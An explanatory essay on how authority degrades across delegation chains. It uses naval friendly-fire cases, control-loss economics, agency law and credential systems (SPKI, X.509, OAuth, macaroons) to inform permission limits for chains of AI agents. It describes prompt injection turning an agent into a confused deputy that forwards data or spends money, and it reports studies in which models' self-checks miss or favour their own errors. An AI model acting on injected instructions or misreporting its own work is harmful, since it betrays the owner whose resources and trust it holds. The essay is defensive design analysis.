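The investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. Fogarty had judged Rogers mainly on the information Rogers received from his crew. Under the later standard, Rogers might have been judged more harshly, because his ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude throughout.

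The *Gettysburg* investigators also placed some responsibility higher up the chain of command, concluding that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk. It is unclear whether or how severely anyone was punished, because the Navy blacked out those passages. Air Force Times reported that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, but The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

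### Five minutes without an order to stop

The carrier's staff included a battle watch captain, an officer on duty who could overrule the *Gettysburg*. Air Force Times places both missile launches between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the staff had taken for an enemy missile. Then someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us."

Investigators found that the battle watch captain did not "negate" the engagement, or order the ship to hold or cease fire, for almost five minutes after it was first reported. Others did try to intervene. TWZ mentions ceasefire calls that the crew ignored or did not hear.

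The time available for a veto was much shorter. The first report reached the staff about when the first missile launched, so nobody there could realistically have prevented that launch. The second missile followed about a minute later. A superior who understood the radio call at once and had a clear line to the cruiser might have stopped it, but the order came after five minutes, roughly four minutes too late. The delay was longer than the whole time Rogers had known about the airliner. For the same reason, anyone who sets halt times for AI agents should count from the first sign of trouble, not from the order to stop.

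An earlier order to stop could still have protected other aircraft. The *Gettysburg* had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. The battle watch captain had not yet ordered anyone to stop, so the captain's intervention was not what protected that pilot.

The fighter crews knew what was happening before anyone else, but they had no authority over the cruiser. The lawyer saw the evidence but presumably had no power to order a ceasefire. The battle watch captain had that power but did not use it in time. The cruiser could keep firing without a reply from the carrier. If it had needed approval for each shot, the five minutes without a reply would have saved both fighters, but the same delay could have led to the loss of a ship on a night when the incoming missiles were real.

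### Who fired over Kuwait and near Hormuz

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, which suggested missiles fired from the ground. The magazine New Lines used the incident to warn about AI systems before anyone had established whether one was involved.

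Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American aircraft, soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwait's airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) attributes this to unnamed US officials and says Central Command would not comment during the investigation. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, notes that the early official statements did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air, so the first announcement may have been vague rather than false.

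The newer explanation has problems too. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* finds it highly improbable that a pilot would make the same mistake three times, especially at close range. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes losses up to September 2026, attributes the loss of the three aircraft only to "friendly fire over Kuwait" and warns that its totals may change as attributions change. No final findings appear to be public. In December the Associated Press still named Kuwaiti air defences as the cause.

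If the press reports are right, the relevant facts are what one pilot saw, what his controllers told him and what they had authorised him to shoot. Someone who had blamed a ground battery in March would have drawn lessons about automatic modes and distant headquarters instead. Until investigators publish their findings, the incident is not evidence for or against automation.

The cause of the F-16's loss near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is just as unsettled. In *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Slayton (2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary view that another American aircraft was responsible, and says it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. Central Command's statement did not identify the other aircraft or say whether it had a crew. The helicopter shootdown of 1994, in which 26 people died, shows more clearly that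 pilots can mistakenly shoot down friendly aircraft without a computer choosing the target.

The Pentagon will also now say "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire", according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The new term fits the cruiser cases awkwardly, because the *Gettysburg*'s missiles went where her crew aimed them, but the crew was mistaken about what they were aiming at.

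### What depth contributed

Neither cruiser case separates the effect of the number of command levels from other causes. Rogers was receiving bad reports and directing a gunfight, with an inexperienced officer in an important post. The *Gettysburg*'s captain had failing equipment and a crew that barely knew the rest of the strike group. Removing a level of command would have fixed none of these problems. Rogers could probably have fired in self-defence without Less's approval, and the *Gettysburg* did fire without waiting for the carrier.

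Training does not explain everything either. The Navy had given the *Vincennes* its highest readiness rating shortly before she sailed, although she missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because she left early. Time was not the only constraint. While Less had about three minutes and no independent information to check, the battle watch captain had a radio call from the aircraft under fire and let almost five minutes pass. An extra level of command helps only if the person there has independent information and is ready to object quickly.

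Having many people relay information did more damage on the *Vincennes* than having many people hold authority. The consoles showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but someone reported a wrong one over the voice net, and the senior air-warfare officer passed it on because he trusted that person. Fogarty proposed displaying altitude directly on the large screens, so the captain could see it without relying on those intermediaries. In a chain of AI agents, the equivalent would be to let whoever approves an action see the original record as well as the last agent's summary.

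## Theories of delegation through several levels in organisations and law

On the *Vincennes*, a wrong altitude caused harm because one officer passed it on without checking it. Economists had studied this kind of failure since the 1960s to explain why companies don't keep growing for ever. One answer was that orders and information become less accurate at every level they pass through.

### How much of an instruction survives

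Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, supposed that a subordinate carries out only a fraction, *a*, of what a superior intends. He called the shortfall *control loss*. If the fraction is the same at each handover and nobody recovers what has gone missing, aⁿ of the principal's intentions survive n handovers. At a = 0.95, two handovers keep 90% and four keep 81%. (Williamson counted levels of staff, including the top one, so his exponent is one less than his number of levels.)

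Williamson took his idea that control is lost between levels partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote Bartlett's account of a drawing of an owl that became a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it, each copying the previous version. Williamson expected some loss even if every subordinate wanted exactly what the boss wanted, and more if they didn't.

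In the model, a firm's size has a limit because wages grow faster than useful work as the firm adds levels. If each manager directs ten people, an extra level multiplies the wage bill by ten but useful work by only 9.5. Eventually, another level costs more than it earns. The closer *a* is to 1, the more levels are worth having.

Marris and Mueller rejected this conclusion, arguing that monitoring could offset the errors, so that a firm could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. This is less obviously true of an order than it is of a drawing. A warehouse worker told to send a customer 1,000 kettles may guess that the customer ordered one, and so act closer to the boss's intention than by following the instruction literally.

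Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also think that control can collapse suddenly. In their simulation, a boss needs good information to ask good questions, and good questions to get good information. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, but only after they assumed that distortion grows disproportionately as the boss's understanding gets worse. In an earlier version without that assumption, control fluctuated but didn't collapse. They accept that the model doesn't prove anything by itself, but it is a reason not to expect a long-running chain to give gradual warning of failure.

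How much control is lost between levels may depend on what the superior is trying to control. A 1978 field study, *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare supervising how people work with measuring what they produce. Control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because local conditions determined it. The questionnaires covered styles of management, so they can't show whether a particular order was passed down unchanged. Still, an instruction such as "refund £40 to this customer" would probably pass through a chain of agents with less distortion than advice on how to treat customers.

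*Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives control loss from a theory of social influence and concludes that contact between people at the same level can limit it, especially where superiors have many subordinates. Two sub-agents that compared their instructions might likewise notice that the instructions conflicted.

### Deep chains and wide ones

A principal can remove levels only by giving each supervisor more people or agents to direct. The table shows three ways to direct 10,000 workers. The last column gives the fraction each handover would have to preserve for the whole chain to do as well as the one in the first row.

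| Delegates per supervisor | Handovers | Supervisors, including the top | Intentions kept if a = 0.95 | Value of *a* needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 2 | 101 | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 95% | 81% |

If *a* stays fixed, the widest arrangement is always best. But a supervisor with a hundred subordinates has a tenth as much time for each as a supervisor with ten, so *a* will probably fall. If it falls below about 90%, the principal would do better with four handovers and smaller teams. Finding the best shape requires measuring how fast *a* falls as fan-out rises.

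Although a software orchestrator doesn't get tired, Tomašev and colleagues expect a central one to run into limits of speed and computing power. They also doubt that any single ratio of supervisors to subordinates suits every task, because sensitive work may justify closer and more expensive supervision.

The model gives the same score, "81% of intentions kept", whether every order arrives slightly distorted or four orders in five arrive intact and the fifth loses the word "not". The difference matters for safety because a shop could tolerate slight distortion in every order, but not the loss of "not" from "do not pay this supplier twice".

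### Adding a check at each handover

Suppose each handover introduces an error with probability *e*, and a check catches and corrects a fraction *c* of those errors. The probability that a handover leaves no uncorrected error is then 1 − *e*(1 − *c*). If *e* is 5% and *c* is 80%, that probability is 99% for one handover and about 96% for four in a row.

Agents checking their own work correct fewer than 80% of their errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, examined ten agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked almost every solution, but detected only 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of the ones they detected, which gives a *c* of about 30%. With *e* still at 5%, four handovers would keep 87%, compared with 81% without any checks.

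An agent that finds an error it can't repair could stop. For a refund, a delay is usually better than a wrong payment. If every detected error halted the chain, undetected errors would spoil between 7% and 8% of jobs. But false alarms would also halt it. The agents failed to pass nearly 10% of their correct solutions, which mattered little in the study because so many solutions were wrong. If 95% of handovers were sound, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false, and roughly a third of error-free four-step jobs would be stopped. Patriot had the same problem because missiles were rare among thousands of friendly flights.

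These figures come from whole tasks, not from instructions passed between agents, so they illustrate the formula but don't establish the values of *e* and *c* in a real chain.

### When the checker shares the mistake

Two independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%, and a long enough series of such checks would catch nearly all of them. But a second check that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes how this can happen in programming. An agent misreads a specification, then writes a program and its tests from the same misreading, so the program passes.

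*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that the errors a checker can't detect set a minimum error rate, which is higher when the checker is related to the system it checks. If a model made mistakes in 5% of handovers and could not detect 30% of them, adding copies of it as checkers could never bring the error rate below 1.5% per handover. Over four handovers, about 6% of jobs would still go wrong.

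Some models favour their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images, without saying which model had produced each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was their own as when it came from another model. Hiding the proposed answer and asking for a fresh one didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. These were small models working on images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the large models that run most agents.

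Using a different company's model reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, which suggests that better models may not be better at checking one another.

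*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports stronger correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These correlations overstate how much the models share blind spots. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have made the same large "error", although none has a blind spot.

In the most direct comparison, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by one model. Two reviews by that model, working in fresh sessions, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a stronger outside model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than the original. Song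 couldn't verify some of the same-model records.

A copy can still be a useful checker if it has something new to look at. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source that the first agent missed, or investigate a disagreement between several attempts. In the shop, a copy of the payment agent would probably accept the agent's explanation if it read nothing else, but it could catch the mistake by comparing the payment with the owner's original request and the till receipt.

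### The right to decide and control over the decision

A principal can lose control even when every instruction arrives intact. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. For example, a board of directors may have the right to reject any plan but approve whatever the managers propose.

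In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and proposes one to a superior, who may also investigate. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If she learns nothing, she approves the proposal. Approving it is rational if some projects are disastrous, which makes choosing blindly dangerous, and if the subordinate's favourite is on average worth something to her. Neither condition implies that the proposal is what she would have chosen.

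The second assumption may fail for AI agents. If an agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted instructions, its proposal may leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. An uninformed principal who suspects this should refuse or find out more rather than approve by default.

Aghion and Tirole also explain why a superior might give up the formal right to decide. Let B be the value of her best project, p the chance that she is informed, q the chance that the subordinate is, and k the share of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite project. If she keeps the right to decide, she expects pB + (1 − p)qkB, less the cost of her investigation. If she gives it up, she expects qkB + (1 − q)pB, less that cost.

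If B = 100, k = 0.8, p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, keeping control is worth 58 to the superior and giving it up is worth 55. But a subordinate who cannot be overruled has more reason to search hard, and the superior has less reason to investigate. If this raises q to 0.7 and lowers p to 0.2, giving up control is worth 62.

In this example, delegating helps only because the subordinate puts in extra effort. If neither side changes its behaviour, the principal does at least as well by keeping control, ignoring the cost of investigating. People lose heart when a boss keeps overruling them, but there is no obvious reason why a software agent would, so this argument for handing over the final decision is much weaker for software agents than for employees. The remaining argument is that delegating saves the principal time.

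Real authority also passes to subordinates without anyone deciding that it should. A superior with many subordinates can give each less attention, and one facing an urgent decision makes only a cursory investigation. Admiral Less had the right to stop the *Vincennes* from firing, but everything he knew about the aircraft came from the ship's crew, who wanted to fire. In the model, subordinates whose aims differ sharply from the superior's also have a reason to withhold information that would help her overrule them.

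Veto control appears in the model as "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead and the superior can reverse the project at some loss to herself. She does so only when she would lose more by leaving it alone. A veto is therefore worth less to her the more she loses by undoing the action. If the action can't be undone and she hasn't objected beforehand, she has in effect delegated the decision completely, regardless of any formal right to object.

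Authority delegated inside a firm may be less secure than it looks, even when the transfer is deliberate. The study notes *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* summarise a later model in which a boss can't give away the right to decide. She can only promise to approve her subordinates' choices, and she may break that promise. This helps a principal who wants to be able to take authority back.

### Whether a delegate may delegate

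The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate may not delegate further. Someone who chooses an agent relies on that agent's honesty and judgement, and has not agreed to rely on a stranger's. The rule does not apply if the principal consents, expressly or by implication. It also does not apply if the custom of the trade allows sub-agents, if the work can't be done without them, if an emergency requires one, or if the task needs no judgement, such as delivering a letter.

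India's Contract Act of 1872, which drew heavily on English law, sets out who is liable once an agent has brought in somebody else.

| How the new person came in | Who answers to the principal | Whether that person's acts bind the principal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had authority to appoint a sub-agent | The agent answers for everything the sub-agent does. The sub-agent answers directly only for fraud or wilful wrong. | Yes |
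| The agent had no such authority | The agent, who also answers to outsiders | No |
| The agent had authority to name someone to act for the principal | The person named, who becomes the principal's own agent. The first agent answers only for choosing with reasonable care. | Yes |

Under the same Act, ending an agent's authority also ends the authority of every sub-agent the agent appointed. In software, revoking an agent's authority has this effect only if someone builds it in.

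The difference between the first and third rows can determine who pays. In the English case *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner's agents appointed a man in Japan, with the owner's consent, to sell a ship. He bought it himself and resold it at a profit. The court made him give the profit to the owner because the consent had created a direct relationship between them. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), Barclays asked a second bank to insure a customer's goods. The second bank failed to do so, and the goods burned. The customer recovered nothing from either bank, because it had no contract with the second and its contract with Barclays excluded liability.

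In American law, a sub-agent owes duties to both the appointing agent and the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary that the American Law Institute published in 2006, also requires an agent to have authority before appointing a sub-agent. But it treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. On that view, the shop's three agents are more like tills than employees, so the maxim doesn't apply to them directly, and courts look for the person or company behind each one.

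A designer can still use the maxim as a default, so that no agent creates another without explicit permission. Its original reason fits AI agents imperfectly. If an orchestrator starts a copy of itself, the principal is still relying on the same model's judgement, but the copy works from instructions she never saw, perhaps with access she didn't expect it to have. Permission to sub-delegate should therefore specify what the new agent may do as well as which model it runs on.

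Courts often hold a superior liable for a subordinate's harm if the superior could have intervened and the subordinate can't pay. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for making liability also depend on real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries would bear more responsibility than one with many. Applied to AI agents, this rule would reward an owner for starting so many that she couldn't supervise any of them, although it seems fair to a superior who could not have known about the harm.

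### Google DeepMind's proposal

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero proposed a framework that applies much of this theory to AI agents. They report no tests of whether its safeguards work.

The *zone of indifference* is a term from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the boundary of this zone, and the systems carry out any request that doesn't break a definite rule. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may become an "unthinking router", so a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom without any agent questioning it.

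Suppose the shop owner asks for a tidier customer list. One agent turns this into an instruction to remove inactive customers, and the next deletes their records, including invoices that she needs for her taxes. No single instruction looks harmful. Under the framework, agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in context, and then question the delegator or ask a person. The agent would have to judge which doubts are worth raising, and the framework doesn't include a method for building an agent that does this well.

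Under the framework, an agent would need explicit confirmation before starting an irreversible task, and the liability firebreaks along the chain would be stricter. In high-stakes work, permission would last only as long as the immediate task. The framework also calls for "steeper authority gradients", meaning a larger gap in authority between delegator and delegate. Yet it notes elsewhere that a steep gradient can stop junior staff from voicing concerns, and that AI agents may already be reluctant to challenge a request. The delegate's objections would be most valuable before an irreversible action, so a designer who followed this advice would have to protect the delegate's ability to object.

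A second tension is that making tasks easier to check can lengthen the chain. The framework would let an agent delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and would keep splitting a task until each piece is small enough to check. Smaller pieces should raise *c*, the share of errors that a check catches. But if each round of splitting passes through another agent, it also adds a handover, with its own chance of error. Nobody has supplied the figures needed to tell whether the chain gains overall. An orchestrator that did all the splitting itself would avoid the extra depth but increase fan-out.

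The proposal is most specific about monitoring along a chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract with C and no way to monitor it, and B may not want to reveal who its supplier is. B would therefore monitor C, sign a report on C's work and send it to A. A would check B's own work and whether B had properly verified C's. A third party would certify B's methods to give A grounds for trusting B. The proposal also suggests permission tokens that each agent can narrow before passing them on.

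B's signature would not prove that B had checked C's work carefully. If A receives only a quality score of 0.87 and a signature, A has the formal right to reject the work but no independent reason to do so, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The certificate helps only if the certifier tested B on the kinds of mistakes C makes. If B and C are copies of one model, B may miss those mistakes for the same reason C made them. Tomašev and colleagues list dependence on a few underlying models among the dangers to the whole system, but their monitoring scheme doesn't require B and C to be different models.

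## Formal models of permission limits in computer systems

Programmers had to limit delegated authority long before AI agents existed, because a program on a shared computer may work for several people at once. They developed exact rules for what authority one program can pass to another, and they have proofs for some of those rules.

### A program with two sources of authority

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, which translates human-written code into machine code, and name a file to receive debugging notes. The engineers had also let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could save statistics there, but that directory also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the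 billing records.

The compiler had the right to change that file and the customer did not, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy calls a program a *confused deputy* when someone who lacks its legitimate authority gets it to act for them. The compiler worked for both the company and the customer, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a particular file.

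The obvious fixes didn't work. The engineers couldn't stop customers from sending output to the directory altogether, because some people had good reason to put files there. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The engineers added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

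An AI agent can become a confused deputy if it reads an email with an instruction to forward the shop's customer list. The sender has no right to the list, but the agent does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* classes this attack, known as *prompt injection*, as a form of Hardy's problem. Agents are easier to misdirect than the compiler was, since they may act on ordinary language from almost anything they read. A chain adds more deputies that can be misdirected. If the payment agent has a general login to the bank, anyone who can instruct the accounts agent may be able to spend the owner's money.

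### Passing on only what one holds

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, which identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for her own output file. She couldn't supply one for the billing file because she didn't have one. A program in such a system can hand over only the capabilities it holds, so it can't delegate more authority than it has.

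A program that holds several capabilities must still choose the right one for each action. If an agent holds one capability for a shop's bank account and another for a supplier's, a message could lead it to pay from the wrong account. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks and proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

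In the late 1990s an internet standards group applied the same idea to signed certificates in a design called SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure). *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997) compares a capability to cash, which anyone holding it can spend. An SPKI certificate is more like a cheque, because it names the cryptographic key that may use it.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) explains how certificates combine. Each certificate specifies who issued it, who receives it, whether the recipient may delegate further, what it permits and when it is valid. If the recipient issues a second certificate, the second recipient gets only the permissions that both certificates allow, and only while both are valid.

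Suppose the shop owner lets the refund agent make payments of up to £40 until Friday. The refund agent then issues the payment agent a certificate for payments of up to £100 until Sunday. The payment agent can still pay only up to £40 until Friday, because the bank allows only what both grants permit. If the accounts agent, which has read-only access, issued a certificate for payments, it would not authorize any payments, because the accounts agent has no permission to make them.

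Ellison's group saw no benefit in a rule that lets someone grant a permission but not use it, because that person can create a second key and grant the permission to it. An agent could get around the rule in the same way by starting a sub-agent. The rule would help only if something outside the agent controlled who received the permission. The opposite rule, which lets an agent use a permission but not pass it on, is more useful, and SPKI includes it.

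### The dispute over depth in SPKI

Ellison describes a US military network firewall with a single rule, which lets the Secretary of Defense delegate access. The permission passes down through the ranks to an enlisted man, who can use one kind of connection but can't delegate that right. The firewall doesn't need a list of everyone in the armed forces, but it also can't determine how many ranks there should be.

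In the 1997 draft, Ellison and colleagues let the issuer set a number from 0 to 254, or infinity, for how many more times the permission could be passed on. The default was 0, and each certificate in the chain needed a smaller number than the one before. The shop owner could give the refund agent a 2, the refund agent could give the accounts agent a 1, and the accounts agent could give the payment agent a 0. If the owner had given the refund agent a 1, the payment agent's certificate would have been invalid.

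By 1999 the group had divided into three camps. Some members wanted no control over delegation. They argued that a ban would fail because anyone forbidden to delegate could lend out their private key, or set up a service that signed whatever the intended delegate asked for. A ban might also, they argued, encourage worse habits than open delegation.

Others wanted a yes-or-no flag for whether a permission could be passed on. The US Commerce Department, for example, might let software manufacturers declare their own cryptographic products fit for export. It would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would need to stop them from passing the permission to anybody else.

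The third camp wanted to keep the numeric depth limit to control how far a permission spread. The group chose the flag because nobody could predict the right number, since a user might always need one more step, such as a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also didn't restrict how many delegates each holder could name. If each holder names five, three levels produce 155 delegates (5 + 25 + 125), while a single level could have a thousand.

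The group had a weaker answer to those who wanted no control over delegation. It assumed that users would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying, and it hoped that the lack of a network connection would hinder signing services. An AI agent is nearly always connected. An agent that may not delegate can still act on other agents' requests if it can exchange messages with them, so the flag prevents very little.

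The argument about prediction is also weaker for a shop than it was for SPKI, because an agent that reaches the limit can ask the owner for another step, and a late refund does little harm. SPKI's designers wanted people to delegate without troubling whoever owned the resource, so a limit that turned out too low defeated the purpose. The flag has a drawback too, since an owner who permits further delegation can't require it to stop after two more steps. Each later delegator decides whether to continue. Ellison records that every option still had supporters after the decision.

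### The number that X.509 kept

Browsers use another kind of certificate, called X.509, to check a website's identity. An X.509 certificate usually connects a name to a key. The organisation that signs it, a certification authority, can also authorise other organisations to sign certificates.

X.509 has a numerical limit on depth. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) lists it among a certificate's basic constraints. Mozilla's source code defines the limit as the maximum number of intermediate certificates that may follow the certificate in a valid chain, not counting any that an authority issues to itself. The final certificate, such as a website's, doesn't count either. In test cases from Android, an authority with a limit of 1 may have one other authority between it and the final certificate, but not two.

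The exception for self-issued certificates resembles SPKI's laptop problem. According to Android's notes, such a certificate can appear when one hierarchy of authorities joins another, and the extra link shouldn't make older certificates fail. A similar exception for AI agents would be dangerous if it covered an agent that starts copies of itself, because successive copies would not count toward the limit.

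A numeric depth limit probably suits X.509 better than it suited SPKI because relatively few organisations act as certification authorities, and they can plan their levels in advance. The authority they delegate is also narrower, since it is the power to vouch for names. But X.509 doesn't control width. An authority with a limit of 0 can't authorise another authority, but it can certify any number of websites.

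### A record of the chain without a limit

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets people authorize an application to act for them without giving it their password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that it presents as proof of permission. In January 2020 the IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension called *token exchange* that lets a service swap a token it has received for one suited to the next service.

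The new token can include the history of the chain. The payment agent's token would name the owner as the person the agent acts for, the payment agent as the current actor, and the accounts agent and the refund agent as earlier actors. But the IETF's rules treat the earlier actors as "informational only" and forbid the bank to use them in its decision. The bank must use the current actor and the token's main contents instead.

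Suppose the token allows "payments" and the payment agent asks to send £400. The list may show that the request came through an agent with read-only access, but the bank can't refuse it for that reason. An investigator could later identify the agents involved, but the money would already be gone.

The token issuer could reduce the scope at each exchange, but the IETF only suggests limiting scope and lifetime as a precaution against abuse. Another token field can name who may act for the owner, but it doesn't limit what that delegate may do.

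The history of a delegation may be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no rules for preserving and validating the path from one exchange to the next. They propose six ways to do this, some of which reveal more of the chain than others. A verified path would help assign blame and detect an unexpected agent, but it wouldn't make the payment agent's permission any smaller than the refund agent's.

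### Tokens that any holder can narrow

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced tokens that let a holder add restrictions, called caveats, without going back to the issuer. According to López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, caveats can limit who uses the token, when, where and for what purpose.

The method in *Macaroons* uses a message authentication code (MAC), a function that turns a secret and a message into a signature. Nobody can produce the signature without the secret, or work out the secret from the signature.

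1. The bank has a secret key K. It issues the owner a token for payments from the shop's account, with the signature s₀ = MAC(K, token).
2. The owner adds the caveat "at most £40" and calculates s₁ = MAC(s₀, caveat). She sends the refund agent the token, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The refund agent adds "only to this customer's card" and calculates s₂ from s₁ in the same way. It passes on s₂ and withholds s₁.
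4. When the payment agent presents the token, the bank starts from K and recalculates every signature. It refuses the payment if the last signature doesn't match or if any caveat isn't met.

The payment agent can't remove the card caveat, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid signature without that caveat. It could add "at most £400", but the £40 caveat would still apply. Each holder can therefore only keep the permission as it is or narrow it.

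However, an agent does not have to narrow a token and may pass on all the authority it holds. Macaroons are also bearer credentials, as López-Alt notes, so a thief can use a stolen one unless a caveat prevents it. Choosing the right caveats is a separate problem. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called CAPMAS, which selects permissions that seem to match the meaning of the task and issues them as macaroons. If CAPMAS selects permissions that are too broad, the macaroons will still have valid signatures and grant the excess authority.

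### Taking a permission back

A token that can be passed on without contacting the issuer is harder to cancel, since the issuer may not know who has a copy. SPKI's designers considered having issuers periodically send out lists of cancelled certificates, but an attacker could keep a cancelled certificate in use by blocking delivery of the next list. The designers therefore decided that a certificate that depends on such a list is invalid unless the checker has a current list.

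The list needs an expiry date, and a cancelled permission can keep working until then. If the bank receives a new list every hour, an agent could keep making payments for up to an hour after the owner cancels its right. Ellison lets the issuer decide how long the list lasts, and the issuer must weigh the likely losses. A fresh check before each action almost removes the delay, but someone must be available to answer every time. Certificates that expire quickly are often simpler, much like a "weapons free" order that ends at noon.

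Revoking a permission may not cancel a request that the agent has already sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a purchase that times out before the agent learns whether it went through. Revoking the permission then stops the agent from trying again, but the seller may already have completed the sale, and only the seller's records can show whether that happened.

### Scope and budgets in the Agentic Principal Chain

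In August 2026 Xabier Muruaga, an independent researcher, combined several of these ideas in the Agentic Principal Chain, the model behind *Bounded Agents*. This model puts the checks in a gateway between the agents and their tools, so nothing a misled agent says can override them.

An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with the scope for the new agent's role:

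(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent may do only what both scopes allow, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. In the shop's original chain, the payment agent would be unable to pay anyone, because it takes its scope from an accounts agent that can only read.

The prohibited combinations address a weakness of simpler permission systems. An agent may need to read the customer list for one purpose and send outside email for another, but by doing both it could leak the list. Muruaga proved that the gateway can prevent every forbidden outcome of this kind if the prohibitions include, for each one, at least one pair of actions it requires, and if the gateway checks actions one at a time. People have to write those prohibitions and may miss one. The record of past actions also resets with each session, so an agent could read the list in one session and send it in the next.

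A delegation budget sets six ceilings, on depth, total potential harm, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Agents can't negotiate these ceilings, which can fall along the chain but never rise.

Whoever deploys the system scores each resource's potential harm from 0 to 1. By default, the number of people or systems affected counts for 40%, irreversibility for 40% and the sensitivity of the data for 20%. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an outside email and 0.88 for a company's main database. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is within its scope and the score is no higher than the agent's remaining harm budget.

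The default setting multiplies the harm ceiling by 0.7 at each handover. The table shows the effect if the principal starts with a ceiling of 1, every scope includes all five resources and nobody has spent anything.

| Handovers | Harm ceiling | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | All five |
| 1 | 0.70 | Team document, calendar entry |
| 2 | 0.49 | Team document, calendar entry |
| 3 | 0.34 | Calendar entry |
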